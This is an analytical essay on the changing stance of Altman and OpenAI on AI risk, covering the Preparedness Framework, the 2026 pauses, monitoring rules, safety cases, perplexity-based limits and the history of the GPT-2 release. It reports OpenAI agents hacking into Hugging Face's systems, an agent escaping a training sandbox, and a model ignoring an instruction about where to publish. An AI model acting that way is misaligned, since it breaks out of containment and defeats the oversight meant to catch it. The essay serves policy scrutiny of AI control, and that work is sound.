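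The three tracked abilities leave out most of what Altman feared in 2015. OpenAI puts the abilities closest to an AI escaping human control in a separate research category. These include acting for a long time without human direction, copying itself and resisting shutdown, and undermining its safeguards. None of them triggers a halt by itself, but if a model has reached High in a tracked ability, OpenAI requires a report on how the company would prevent the model from causing severe harm on its own initiative.

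The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior OpenAI staff, reviews the tests and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject these, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The people responsible for a launch are therefore largely the ones who decide whether to stop it.

Another clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI may do so only if the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards.

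### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to revise the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Altman later called this OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

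OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," he added. That is a fair summary of why OpenAI believes in learning by experience, but it is also a reason to monitor everything from the start.

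The company then stopped several different kinds of work, which news reports tended to run together:

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the July incident | Research runs of its strongest models that could execute code or use tools with internet access | To contain the immediate danger; some runs resumed fairly quickly under tighter controls |
| 7 August | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking |
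| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | To strengthen and attack-test its research systems and extend monitoring |
| Announced 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, still on hold that day | To gather evidence from smaller runs that the model would behave as intended |
| September | Training and testing of its most capable models | An agent had escaped a training sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment |

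In August, OpenAI delayed reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error after it has learned to predict text. This stage can teach models to act by themselves, but other training could continue during the delay.

The August decision about Astra came from a test result. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI acted on a forecast of harm, which is how a threshold is supposed to work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking fears.

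Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew the promise in February 2026. It reasoned that the world might end up less safe if a careful developer paused while careless ones carried on. OpenAI's August pauses show that a company can stop some work on its own for at least a few weeks, but not whether it would do so for a year.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains the company's new safeguards. OpenAI had previously monitored staff use of its strongest models and its biggest training runs, but not every run that used tools. Now detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every piece of text it produces, and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. These can alert staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is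 false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This small rule is more exact than anything Altman has proposed for the industry. It has a trigger, a deadline and a person responsible, and the work stops if there is doubt. But OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

The company also said it would extend the framework. Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team behind the framework in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

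By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it released the model. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI called Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and said it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking.

OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after the first warning about it. This didn't necessarily break the company's rules, which require a halt at the Critical level only until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also limited the strongest hacking functions to trusted testers. But in practice, the highest threshold made OpenAI spend several weeks on security before releasing the model to the public.

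The September pause is harder to assess. On 30 November Altman and Brockman wrote that it had come "at a real competitive cost", and they cited it as a reason for shared rules that would keep a company that stops from falling behind. The order of events suggests that the escape happened after the August changes. If so, the new controls were not enough, although OpenAI had said in August that it was still moving work onto them.

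### Altman's conditions in September and October

On 2 September, the day before Astra's release, Altman told Axios that he suspected OpenAI would from then on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". This was a prediction, and he attached no rule to it. He added that the challenge was getting harder but that OpenAI had better tools to meet it.

About two weeks later he took a firmer position, telling Fortune that OpenAI should not train or release a model unless it could make a credible safety case, meaning a documented argument that people can control and monitor the model and keep it aligned with what they intend. He promised that OpenAI would "not put the world in harm's way" to achieve the technology's benefits.

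Requiring a safety case reverses the burden of proof. Under the 2023 condition, OpenAI would keep releasing models unless the balance turned against doing so, whereas a company that needs a safety case has to stop unless it can show that continuing is safe. The difference matters most when nobody knows whether continuing is safe, which is likely to be usual with a new kind of system.

Altman's standard is also demanding, judging by the kinds of argument OpenAI accepts in its own framework. To show that a model won't cause severe harm by itself, the company can argue that the model:

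- can't carry out such a task alone;
- applies human values reliably in new situations;
- follows instructions, even vague ones, that rule out the harm;
- works under human and AI oversight that would catch it;
- has no way to act on the outside world.

Events in the summer of 2026 weakened several of these arguments. OpenAI's agents could clearly work alone for long periods. One of its models had ignored an instruction about where to publish its results, two sandboxes had failed to contain models, and the monitoring that should have caught the Hugging Face attack wasn't running. A credible safety case for the next model would need new evidence on each of these points.

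Proving that monitoring works is also hard. Researchers can test a monitor by staging harmful actions and counting how many it catches. If it catches all *n* of them, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 3/*n* of similar cases. They would need around 300 staged cases without a miss to show a failure rate below 1 in 100, and around 30,000 to show one below 1 in 10,000. Even then, they would have tested only the kinds of misbehaviour they had thought of.

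An unreleased OpenAI system had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and Altman told Fortune he hadn't expected that so soon. He said he had had almost a decade to get ready and that "we've had time to collectively wrap our heads around it". But he also said that a lot more people were grappling with the issues that week, and that the world was overdue for the conversation. If he is right that it was overdue, nearly four years of ChatGPT had given the public time to prepare but had not led people to use it.

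In the same month, Dario Amodei published an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly. Stanciuc (2026) recounted in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”* that Altman backed the call that day and said OpenAI would give outside testers the same access as its staff. At the end of September, Brockman signed an agreement at the White House to set voluntary industry standards.

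Altman still did not want to reduce public access. In an interview Politico published in early October, he said he would not give up the benefits of AI for a guarantee of no major hacks, scams or misuse, because he expected people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm with it. He said he understood the view that AI is so dangerous that one company should hold it and share the gains, but called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Anthropic, which he had said differed from OpenAI on regulation, replied that its proposed rules would apply only to the most advanced models.

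He then said the world should accept "bounded risks" and "risks that we understand" but not catastrophic ones, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. He thought shutting people out of the technology could also go "horribly wrong", because they would lose their say over the future.

This is a reasonable way to treat a scam. Society has long experience of fraud, and one fraud doesn't make the next one unstoppable. But a risk can be bounded without being understood. The Hugging Face attack turned out to be bounded, yet OpenAI didn't understand the risk beforehand, or it would have been monitoring the model. A company that can't tell in advance whether a risk is bounded can apply Altman's rule only by treating every poorly understood risk as potentially catastrophic, which would stop a good deal of work.

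### The limits proposed on 30 November

By early November, Altman was saying that human control should constrain progress towards superintelligence, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*. On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, he and Brockman turned this into a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*.

They started from the idea that AI should increase people's power over their own lives. They saw this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit, in OpenAI's words, "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future, and thought every leading AI company should be willing to make the same commitment.

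They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be a problem, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). In 2025, Altman proposed solving alignment first and then spreading access to superintelligence. Here he accepts that solving alignment might not be enough.

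Under the proposal's two principles, companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, relaxing them as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. The test for the first threshold would be whether people can still reliably follow what a model is doing (monitorability). Companies would track capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests.

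Altman and Brockman provided no checks or penalties. They also didn't say when the first limit should begin or, as Constantin pointed out, where it should lie. They wrote that society has to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but didn't suggest how it should do so. They didn't mention government either, as Faisal noted, although Amodei had published detailed proposals for legislation hours earlier. They asked less of government than Altman had in 2015 or 2023.

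The clause about growing human abilities could undo the limit if those abilities include what people can do with AI. Imagine a scale on which a skilled person using the best available AI scores 10, and a rule that no AI may score more than three times as much. Companies could then build a system that scores 30. Once people use that system, they may score 30 as well, and the limit would rise to 90. Each release would raise the limit for the next. If the limit depends on what people can do unaided, it would hardly move. Altman and Brockman need to choose between the two meanings, because counting what people can do with AI would mostly limit how fast AI improves, not how capable it can become.

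Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called the OpenAI proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes a little too far, because a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could stop a company even if the ceiling kept rising. But his description fits the proposal as it stood, which had no starting number for the ceiling and no one to check compliance.

Other reactions focused on Altman himself. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) compared the news to a satirical headline, since Altman runs one of the companies that could slow down. The comparison is partly fair, but OpenAI had stopped work on its strongest models only two months earlier, and Altman argued that stopping alone is costly and doesn't stop anyone else.

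By comparison, Amodei announced the same day that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, although he had earlier called for 60. These commitments are modest, but outsiders can tell whether Anthropic keeps them.

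### Whether perplexity can serve as a limit

Any cap on capability needs a measure. Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and perplexity shows how well they do it. If a model gives the tokens that actually occur the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every token a probability of 1 would score 1.

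Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most of what AI can do comes from learning to predict a huge body of text. Developers use many other techniques, but mostly to harness the intelligence a model gains this way. He published OpenAI's own scores, even though this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, because he considered shared safety standards more urgent.

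Researchers outside OpenAI welcomed the figures. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, called perplexity a natural thing to limit. A colleague thought it much better than computing power alone, since companies keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected these reactions in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), agreed that it was a good candidate for one measure among several.

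The measure has two serious weaknesses. It covers only the first stage of training, and it depends on how text is divided into tokens, which varies between companies. If a model gives a one-token word a probability of 1/16, the perplexity is 16. If another company's system splits the same word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, the probability of the whole word is still 1/16, but the perplexity is 4. A rule that ignored this would reward companies for changing how they split words.

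OpenAI's scores illustrate the other weakness. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, they changed little between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that period OpenAI introduced o1 and GPT-5, and most of the improvement in its models came from later stages of training and from teaching them to reason at length. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the scores stayed flat partly because of how they were measured. Mowshowitz doubted that, but OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test with.

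The scores have since started to improve quickly, with a large gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and a further gap to OpenAI's next internal model. A limit might therefore matter more from now on. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Without knowing this, regulators could tell that a company had exceeded the limit but not what its model could now do.

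### Whether limits complete iterative deployment or abandon it

Altman can reasonably present the November proposal as the next stage of the same strategy. The 2023 essay allowed for a change of plan, and in April 2026 Altman expected periods in which OpenAI and others would have to solve serious problems before going further. Under the proposal, companies would still release successive systems below the limit and relax it as they learned. OpenAI also reached this position partly through experience, since the July attack and the September escape changed what it did. On this reading, the company has added a check between rounds of release and learning, which the strategy had always lacked.

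In 2023 Altman thought that mistakes with weaker systems would teach developers to make stronger ones safe. The November proposal instead requires a developer to show first that it can control the stronger system, and most of the evidence can come from tests and staff use. The proposal also limits how capable a system can be, even if the public never gets it. Someone could support the whole proposal and still think that releasing ChatGPT was a mistake.

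At least on catastrophic risk, the proposal therefore seems to depart from the case for gradual release more than complete it. Altman's October interview shows that he still holds the 2023 view on scams, bad advice and disrupted schools. He has in effect split the argument in two, but he hasn't said where the dividing line is. Astra is hard to place because it is dangerous enough to meet OpenAI's highest threshold and is also the company's most widely useful product.

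The November statement is also the kind of abstract warning that gradual release was supposed to improve on. Altman and Brockman ask the public to worry about an AI beyond human understanding, which nobody can try. Their best evidence is that OpenAI's own models escaped during tests, but people outside the company can only read about those escapes. If society decides how far AI may exceed human intelligence, most of the people deciding will have used only systems below that limit.

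## How Altman and OpenAI explained the change in tone

Altman and Brockman's November 2026 warning about an AI beyond human control was closer to Altman's 2015 posts than to his essays of 2024 and early 2025. Altman doesn't seem to have published an explanation of why he moved away from the old warning in between. In his remarks related to the change, he never returns to his argument about an indifferent machine to say which step he stopped believing. He and OpenAI have given shorter reasons to senators, to magazine writers and on the company's website, but most of these explain something slightly different.

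### The 2015 sentence at the Senate hearing

Altman's best opportunity to explain himself came on 16 May 2023, before a U.S. Senate subcommittee. According to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal said Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own biggest long-term nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

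Altman had meant a machine that kills everyone, but he didn't correct the senator and answered about jobs. He expected a significant effect that nobody could predict exactly. He thought GPT-4 would entirely automate some jobs, and believed much better ones would follow. He also asked the senators to think of GPT-4 "as a tool, not a creature".

Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor testifying beside Altman, told Blumenthal that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". When Blumenthal invited Altman to respond, he said that jobs did matter, and that his worst fear was that the field, the technology and the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He thought this could happen in many ways and said it was why he and his colleagues had started the company. "If this technology goes wrong, it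 can go quite wrong," he added.

In this answer Altman neither repeated the 2015 sentence nor withdrew it, since "significant harm" could mean a financial crash or the end of humanity. Blumenthal thanked him, and the next senator asked about elections. Altman still seemed to believe in the larger danger. Six days later he and his co-founders wrote about existential risk, and eight days after that he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. He put the fear in writing but didn't volunteer it to the senators, even when one of them read his own words to him.

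Altman also told the senators why he expected people to cope. When the image editor Photoshop appeared, he said, doctored pictures fooled people for a while, and then people quickly learned that an image might be fake. He said AI would be like that, "but on steroids". However, he also worried that as models improve and make fewer mistakes, users may apply less and less of their own judgement. People learned to distrust photographs because they kept catching fakes, and they get much less practice at spotting errors when a model is nearly always right.

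### The fears Altman called naive

A remark by Altman in *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, the 2023 Atlantic profile, seems at first to be the missing explanation. He said that as a younger adult he had felt fear and anxiety, with "2 percent of excitement mixed in", that people would create something that far surpassed them, and that it would colonise the universe and leave humans behind in the solar system. The writer asked whether he meant as a nature reserve. "Exactly," Altman said, "and that now strikes me as so naive."

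But people survive in that scenario, so Altman was dismissing a fear of being left behind, not the danger he had described in 2015. He didn't say why it was naive either. Later in the profile, the writer asked him about the extinction statement he had signed a few weeks earlier. Altman replied that people should take the risk seriously whether the chance of an existential calamity was 0.5 per cent or 50 per cent. He said he had no exact number but was "closer to the 0.5 than the 50".

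Taken literally, that allows any figure up to about 25 per cent, the midpoint between the two. If he was thinking in ratios, as people often do with small risks, the midpoint is 5 per cent, which is ten times 0.5 and a tenth of 50. He had given no number in 2015, so nobody can tell whether his estimate had fallen.

But his picture of the catastrophe had changed. In 2015 he compared superhuman AI and an engineered virus as separate threats. In 2023 he worried that a misaligned model would make the virus, one that spreads quickly, stays hidden for weeks and kills half the people it infects. He also worried that an AI might hack into nuclear weapons systems. These dangers are more concrete than a machine that "doesn't care about us much either way", and defences such as vaccines and better security could help against them. That may be partly why the threat came to seem more manageable to him,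 though he didn't say so.

The profile also contains some evidence that Altman had become more careful about how he sounded. Years earlier he had told The New Yorker that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land in Big Sur, California, that he could fly to if AI attacked. "I wish I hadn't said it," he told the Atlantic. He seemed to regret the remark more than the fear behind it, since he added that in the worst AI future no gas mask would help anyone.

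Altman came closest to explaining his cheerfulness at a question-and-answer session in 2022, which the profile recounts. He acknowledged that AI could be "really terrible" and that people have to plan for the worst, but said they could still choose to believe in a "great future" and work as hard as they can to reach it. On this account, optimism is an attitude he chose because it is useful. His tone could then brighten without any change in how likely he thinks a disaster is, and his essays would be a poor guide to what he believes.

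Altman's confidence in society also can't explain why he later stopped giving warnings about extinction. He told TIME in May 2023 that people were savvier than the experts thought and concluded, "We can manage this." TIME understood this confidence to depend on releases being safe and incremental. It is a reason to release AI gradually, but Altman held it in the same month that he signed the warning about extinction.

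### "My vibes don't match"

By April 2026 Altman had a different answer. He told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker, who had spent more than a year investigating him and had interviewed him repeatedly, "My vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff," according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. (The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* has "don't really fit with" instead of "don't match".) Altman insisted that safety was still a priority. When the reporters asked for specifics, he said OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

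The remark describes a temperament and gives no reason. Someone can not get along with a group of people and still think their forecast is right. The Decoder took the remark as Altman's explanation of why so many safety researchers had left OpenAI, and it explains that better than it explains his beliefs about superintelligence.

The reporters also asked to interview OpenAI researchers who worked on existential safety. A company representative replied, "What do you mean by 'existential safety'?" and said it wasn't "a thing". Mowshowitz sympathised somewhat because the term isn't standard, but thought a representative should know what it means. An OpenAI employee he quotes said that the alignment team was among the company's largest research programmes and had plenty of computing power. The representative may have been badly prepared, but Altman had signed a public statement on the subject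 three years earlier.

Altman's other reason was the speed of the field. Some people, he said, want a leader who is absolutely sure of what he thinks and never changes, but AI is an area "where things change extremely quickly". This is a good argument against holding on to old opinions out of pride, but it doesn't show which way an opinion should move. Two months earlier, Altman had said he now expected a faster takeoff, which is more dangerous by the reasoning in his 2023 essay.

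David Remnick, the magazine's editor, suggested a better explanation in a radio interview with the two reporters, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. He said Altman might argue that something in the research had made him less alarmed. "He might, but he didn't," Marantz replied. Marantz said Altman had redefined the alignment problem from a threat to civilisation to an annoyance like the Instagram feeds that tempt people to waste time.

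Marantz's criticism is a little harsh on *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman's 2025 essay. Altman used social media feeds as his example of misaligned AI, but he also wanted developers to solve alignment before they made superintelligence widely available. Marantz is right about the larger point, because Altman cited no research finding in the essay either.

Later that month, in *Our principles*, Altman promised that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". The only possible future change he described was a period in which the company might trade some of its users' freedom for more resilience. His example of a past change was the history of GPT-2, which OpenAI had used for the same purpose a year before.

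### What OpenAI withheld in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could write a page or more of coherent prose, although it sometimes described fires burning under water, and a good sample usually took a few tries.

The company published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model, and code for generating text with it. It held back the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, the learned numbers that would let anyone run it. It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time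 to discuss the problem. It called the decision an experiment and said it might be wrong.

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. Over the rest of the year it published larger and larger versions, on dates that CSET also recorded:

| 2019 | Parameters (learned numbers) | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
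| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI also gave the larger versions to outside partners before publishing them. Cornell University researchers found that readers took GPT-2's articles for real news nearly as often as New York Times articles, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). A centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's researchers explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, published in August 2019, that releasing GPT-2 in stages left time to weigh risks against benefits as the models grew.

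The intervals between releases did affect OpenAI's decisions, at least according to its published accounts. In August OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months but warned that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the half-size version, could change that. By November the Cornell group had asked people to rate the text's credibility out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the half-size one, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to publish. It also said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

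Critics had complained from the start, and some researchers suspected a publicity stunt. The EFF, an American digital rights group, thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not it was right to hold the model back, and warned that hinting at dangers without evidence was risky. Vanya Cohen, who had built his own copy of GPT-2, argued that the restriction slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because such models were the best tools for spotting fake text. By November other groups had published larger models, but OpenAI finished its staged release to give the field a complete example of one.

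### OpenAI's retellings and Brundage's reply

In March 2025 OpenAI attributed its handling of GPT-2 to its earlier expectation that AGI would arrive suddenly, which had led it to treat the systems of the time with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes what appears to be an earlier version of the passage, which called the caution "disproportionate". That word is harsher, because "outsized" caution might still be sensible.

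Thirteen months later Altman said the nervousness about GPT-2 was "obviously" misplaced, but added that it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. This doesn't fit well with OpenAI's 2025 account, which presented GPT-2 as an example of the thinking that iterative deployment replaced.

On that last point Altman had moved closer to the view of Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brundage praised most of the March 2025 statement but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. He wrote that GPT-2's release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since OpenAI published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said many security experts had thanked the company for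 its caution, and that "none of it" came from expecting a sudden AGI.

The documents from 2019 mostly support him. OpenAI's stated reasons were about spam, fakery and impersonation, which don't depend on any theory of how AGI will arrive. The company also expected the problems to "grow, rather than diminish, over time", which sounds like a description of gradual progress. But Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that a field hoping to build AGI would need many historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating them. So GPT-2 was partly practice for AGI, which is some evidence against him, although people can also practise for something that arrives slowly.

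Brundage's phrase "released incrementally" fairly describes 2019 as a whole, but is less accurate for OpenAI's first decision. In February, OpenAI announced that it was not releasing the full model and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. The plan to publish in stages came in May.

GPT-2's staged release was also stricter in one respect than the loop Altman described in 2023. OpenAI had already built the full model but held it back while it studied the effects of the smaller versions. Under the 2023 approach, OpenAI can release a stronger system before anyone has finished learning from the last one. If iterative deployment began with GPT-2, it later lost this waiting period, and OpenAI restored something similar only for the most dangerous abilities, through its Preparedness Framework.

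Whether the worry was misplaced depends on what OpenAI could have known at the time. Suppose that in February 2019 it saw a 10 per cent chance that a full release would lead to serious misuse, that waiting nine months would prevent the misuse, and that the misuse would be 50 times as bad as the delay. The expected harm from releasing at once would then have been five times the harm from waiting, so waiting would have been the right decision, even though nine times out of ten it would have looked unnecessary afterwards. Brundage made the same distinction when he accepted that an immediate release would probably have turned out fine but denied that this would have made it responsible.

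Five years later, Clark concluded that someone may have the right idea about the future and still be unlikely to get the timing right. Willison (2024) quoted him in *GPT-2 five years later* and noted that training a GPT-2-class model now cost around $20. Altman's word "misplaced" is fair in that GPT-2 itself posed little danger, but he used it in the same document in which he warned about AI-assisted pathogens and cyberattacks. Mowshowitz thought the 2019 decision was a mistake, but he feared that OpenAI would take the wrong lesson from it, that caution makes a company look silly.

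Brundage's larger complaint was that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist" and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger could justify acting on them. Otherwise, the company would "just keep shipping". He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, similarly told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be offering advance justifications for actions that might not match its earlier safety standards.

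Neither man could prove what OpenAI intended, and the company didn't respond to Nolan's request for comment. But the statement is easy to read that way, because its only historical example is a case of too much caution. OpenAI could have balanced it with a release that went badly, such as the early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft tested in India without a required safety review, which the New Yorker reporters later described. Eighteen months after Brundage's complaint, Altman instead put the burden on OpenAI, saying it shouldn't train or release a model without a credible safety case.

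### Evidence, money or audience

Altman's own reasons leave much unexplained, so other people have proposed different ones. The most charitable comes from Remnick, who suggests that new evidence changed Altman's mind. Another is that OpenAI came to depend on customers and investors, and talk of extinction might scare them off. Farrow and Marantz suggest that Altman tells each audience what it wants to hear. Their reporting begins before OpenAI existed, when many of the researchers best able to build advanced AI were also the most afraid of it. Marantz said Altman had to tell these researchers he was as scared as they were in order to recruit them.

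These theories imply different timing. If evidence moved Altman, his tone should have changed soon after particular findings and become more pessimistic after bad ones. If money moved him, his tone should have softened as OpenAI took on investors and began selling products. If he fits his message to the audience, he should have told different audiences different things in the same weeks.

| Date | OpenAI's situation | Tone about the danger |
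|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Doesn't exist yet | "Greatest threat" to humanity |
| 2019 | Adds a for-profit arm; Microsoft invests $1 billion | Withholds GPT-2 over misuse |
| June 2020 | Begins offering GPT-3 to developers | – |
| January to mid-2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 on sale; Microsoft has reportedly invested $12 billion more | "Lights-out", existential risk, extinction |
| September 2024 | Reportedly about to raise around $6 billion | *The Intelligence Age*, no mention of alignment |
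| First half of 2025 | Trump in office; huge data centre plans | Mostly optimistic essays |
| November 2025 | Completed its conversion to a for-profit company the month before | "Potentially catastrophic" |
| April 2026 | Has raised $122 billion; plans to go public | "My vibes don't match" |
| August to November 2026 | Its agents have hacked Hugging Face | Pauses, safety cases, limits |

The last row is the best evidence that events can change Altman's tone. The attack came in July, the first pauses followed within weeks, and Altman demanded safety cases in September, after OpenAI had found that Astra met its highest threshold for hacking. No comparable event explains the softening in 2024. Altman didn't cite ChatGPT's record as his reason in *The Intelligence Age*, though OpenAI could point to hundreds of millions of people using it without a catastrophe, and he told Axios in September 2026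 that things had "gone better than people thought". That record is also weak evidence about the risks of superintelligence.

In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI explains its earlier and current views of AGI and notes that models have become steadily more useful. Here too, OpenAI doesn't say which results changed its mind or when.

The simple version of the commercial theory, that OpenAI softened its message as soon as it had something to sell, doesn't fit what Altman and the company said in 2023. When Altman spoke of "lights-out" to an audience of investors that year, OpenAI had been selling access to its models for more than two and a half years, and had taken Microsoft's money for longer. The strongest language came later, in mid-2023, when OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and warned that such AI might "lead to the disempowerment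 of humanity or even human extinction".

OpenAI's warnings may have been good for business in 2023, because it was competing for researchers who cared about safety. It promised the superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, told the New Yorker reporters that the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool". Four people who worked on or closely with the team said it received between 1 and 2 per cent. The reporters also wrote that OpenAI reserved better chips for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024.

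Mowshowitz mostly favours this explanation. He thinks Altman played up the risks when that was useful and now plays them down because that is useful. But he also suspects that Altman stayed candid for longer than was good for the business, though he isn't sure, since candour may have been necessary to keep employees. His uncertainty points to a weakness in the theory. Unless someone can say beforehand which tone will be more profitable, the profit motive could explain a shift from calm to alarm just as easily as the shift from alarm in 2023 to calm in 2024.

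Spending is therefore a better measure of OpenAI's priorities than its statements. If the figures from the four team members are right, OpenAI's 2023 budget already gave the problem a lower priority than its announcement did, and the later essays brought the language closer to the budget. The softer tone then looks less like a change of mind.

The theory that Altman adapts what he says to his audience explains the Senate hearing well. He talked about jobs after Blumenthal suggested them, and went a little further when Marcus asked for something worse. Farrow says Altman "very often wants what you want in this moment". Farrow also reports that Altman spoke about the deep roots of feeling like a people pleaser and described himself as averse to conflict.

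Officials in the Biden administration told the reporters that Altman had urged them to regulate AI more heavily. After Trump took office, Altman called approval requirements "disastrous". When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in February 2026 over limits on military use, Altman publicly backed Anthropic while privately negotiating for the same contract, according to Marantz.

But the investors' event in January 2023 is a problem as well for the theory that Altman fits his message to his audience. He told venture capitalists there that everyone might die, which was not what they had come to hear. The Trump administration was also unlikely to welcome his request at the UN for common safety standards, which he made one day after the president had rejected global regulation of AI. Altman seems to adapt to his audience more when someone is questioning him than when he writes or speaks on a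 formal stage.

Marantz told Remnick that Altman must have been lying either in 2015 or now. That leaves out the possibility that Altman honestly changed his mind. It also leaves out Farrow's view that Altman often believes what he is saying when he says it. If Farrow is right, Altman may have been sincere both times.

These theories leave out staff departures, which may explain the company's statements better than they explain Altman's. Seven people signed the February 2019 announcement of GPT-2, and Altman wasn't one of them. By March 2025 at least five of them had left. Dario and Daniela Amodei and Clark went to Anthropic, and Sutskever and Brundage left later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in 2024 that nearly half the staff who worked on long-term risks had left. The company may therefore have had fewer people with reason to defend its earlier caution when it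 wrote about its own history.

The departures roughly coincided with the softer tone. Sutskever, who had co-written the May 2023 warning about existential risk, left in the same year that Altman published *The Intelligence Age*. But the departures may have been an effect of the change. Leike said when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The departures also can't explain why the warnings came back in 2026, when those people had not returned to OpenAI.

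### Altman's reluctance about limits

In November 2026 Altman said that limits were "not a natural position for me", one of the few times he has described a change in his public position as going against his own inclinations.

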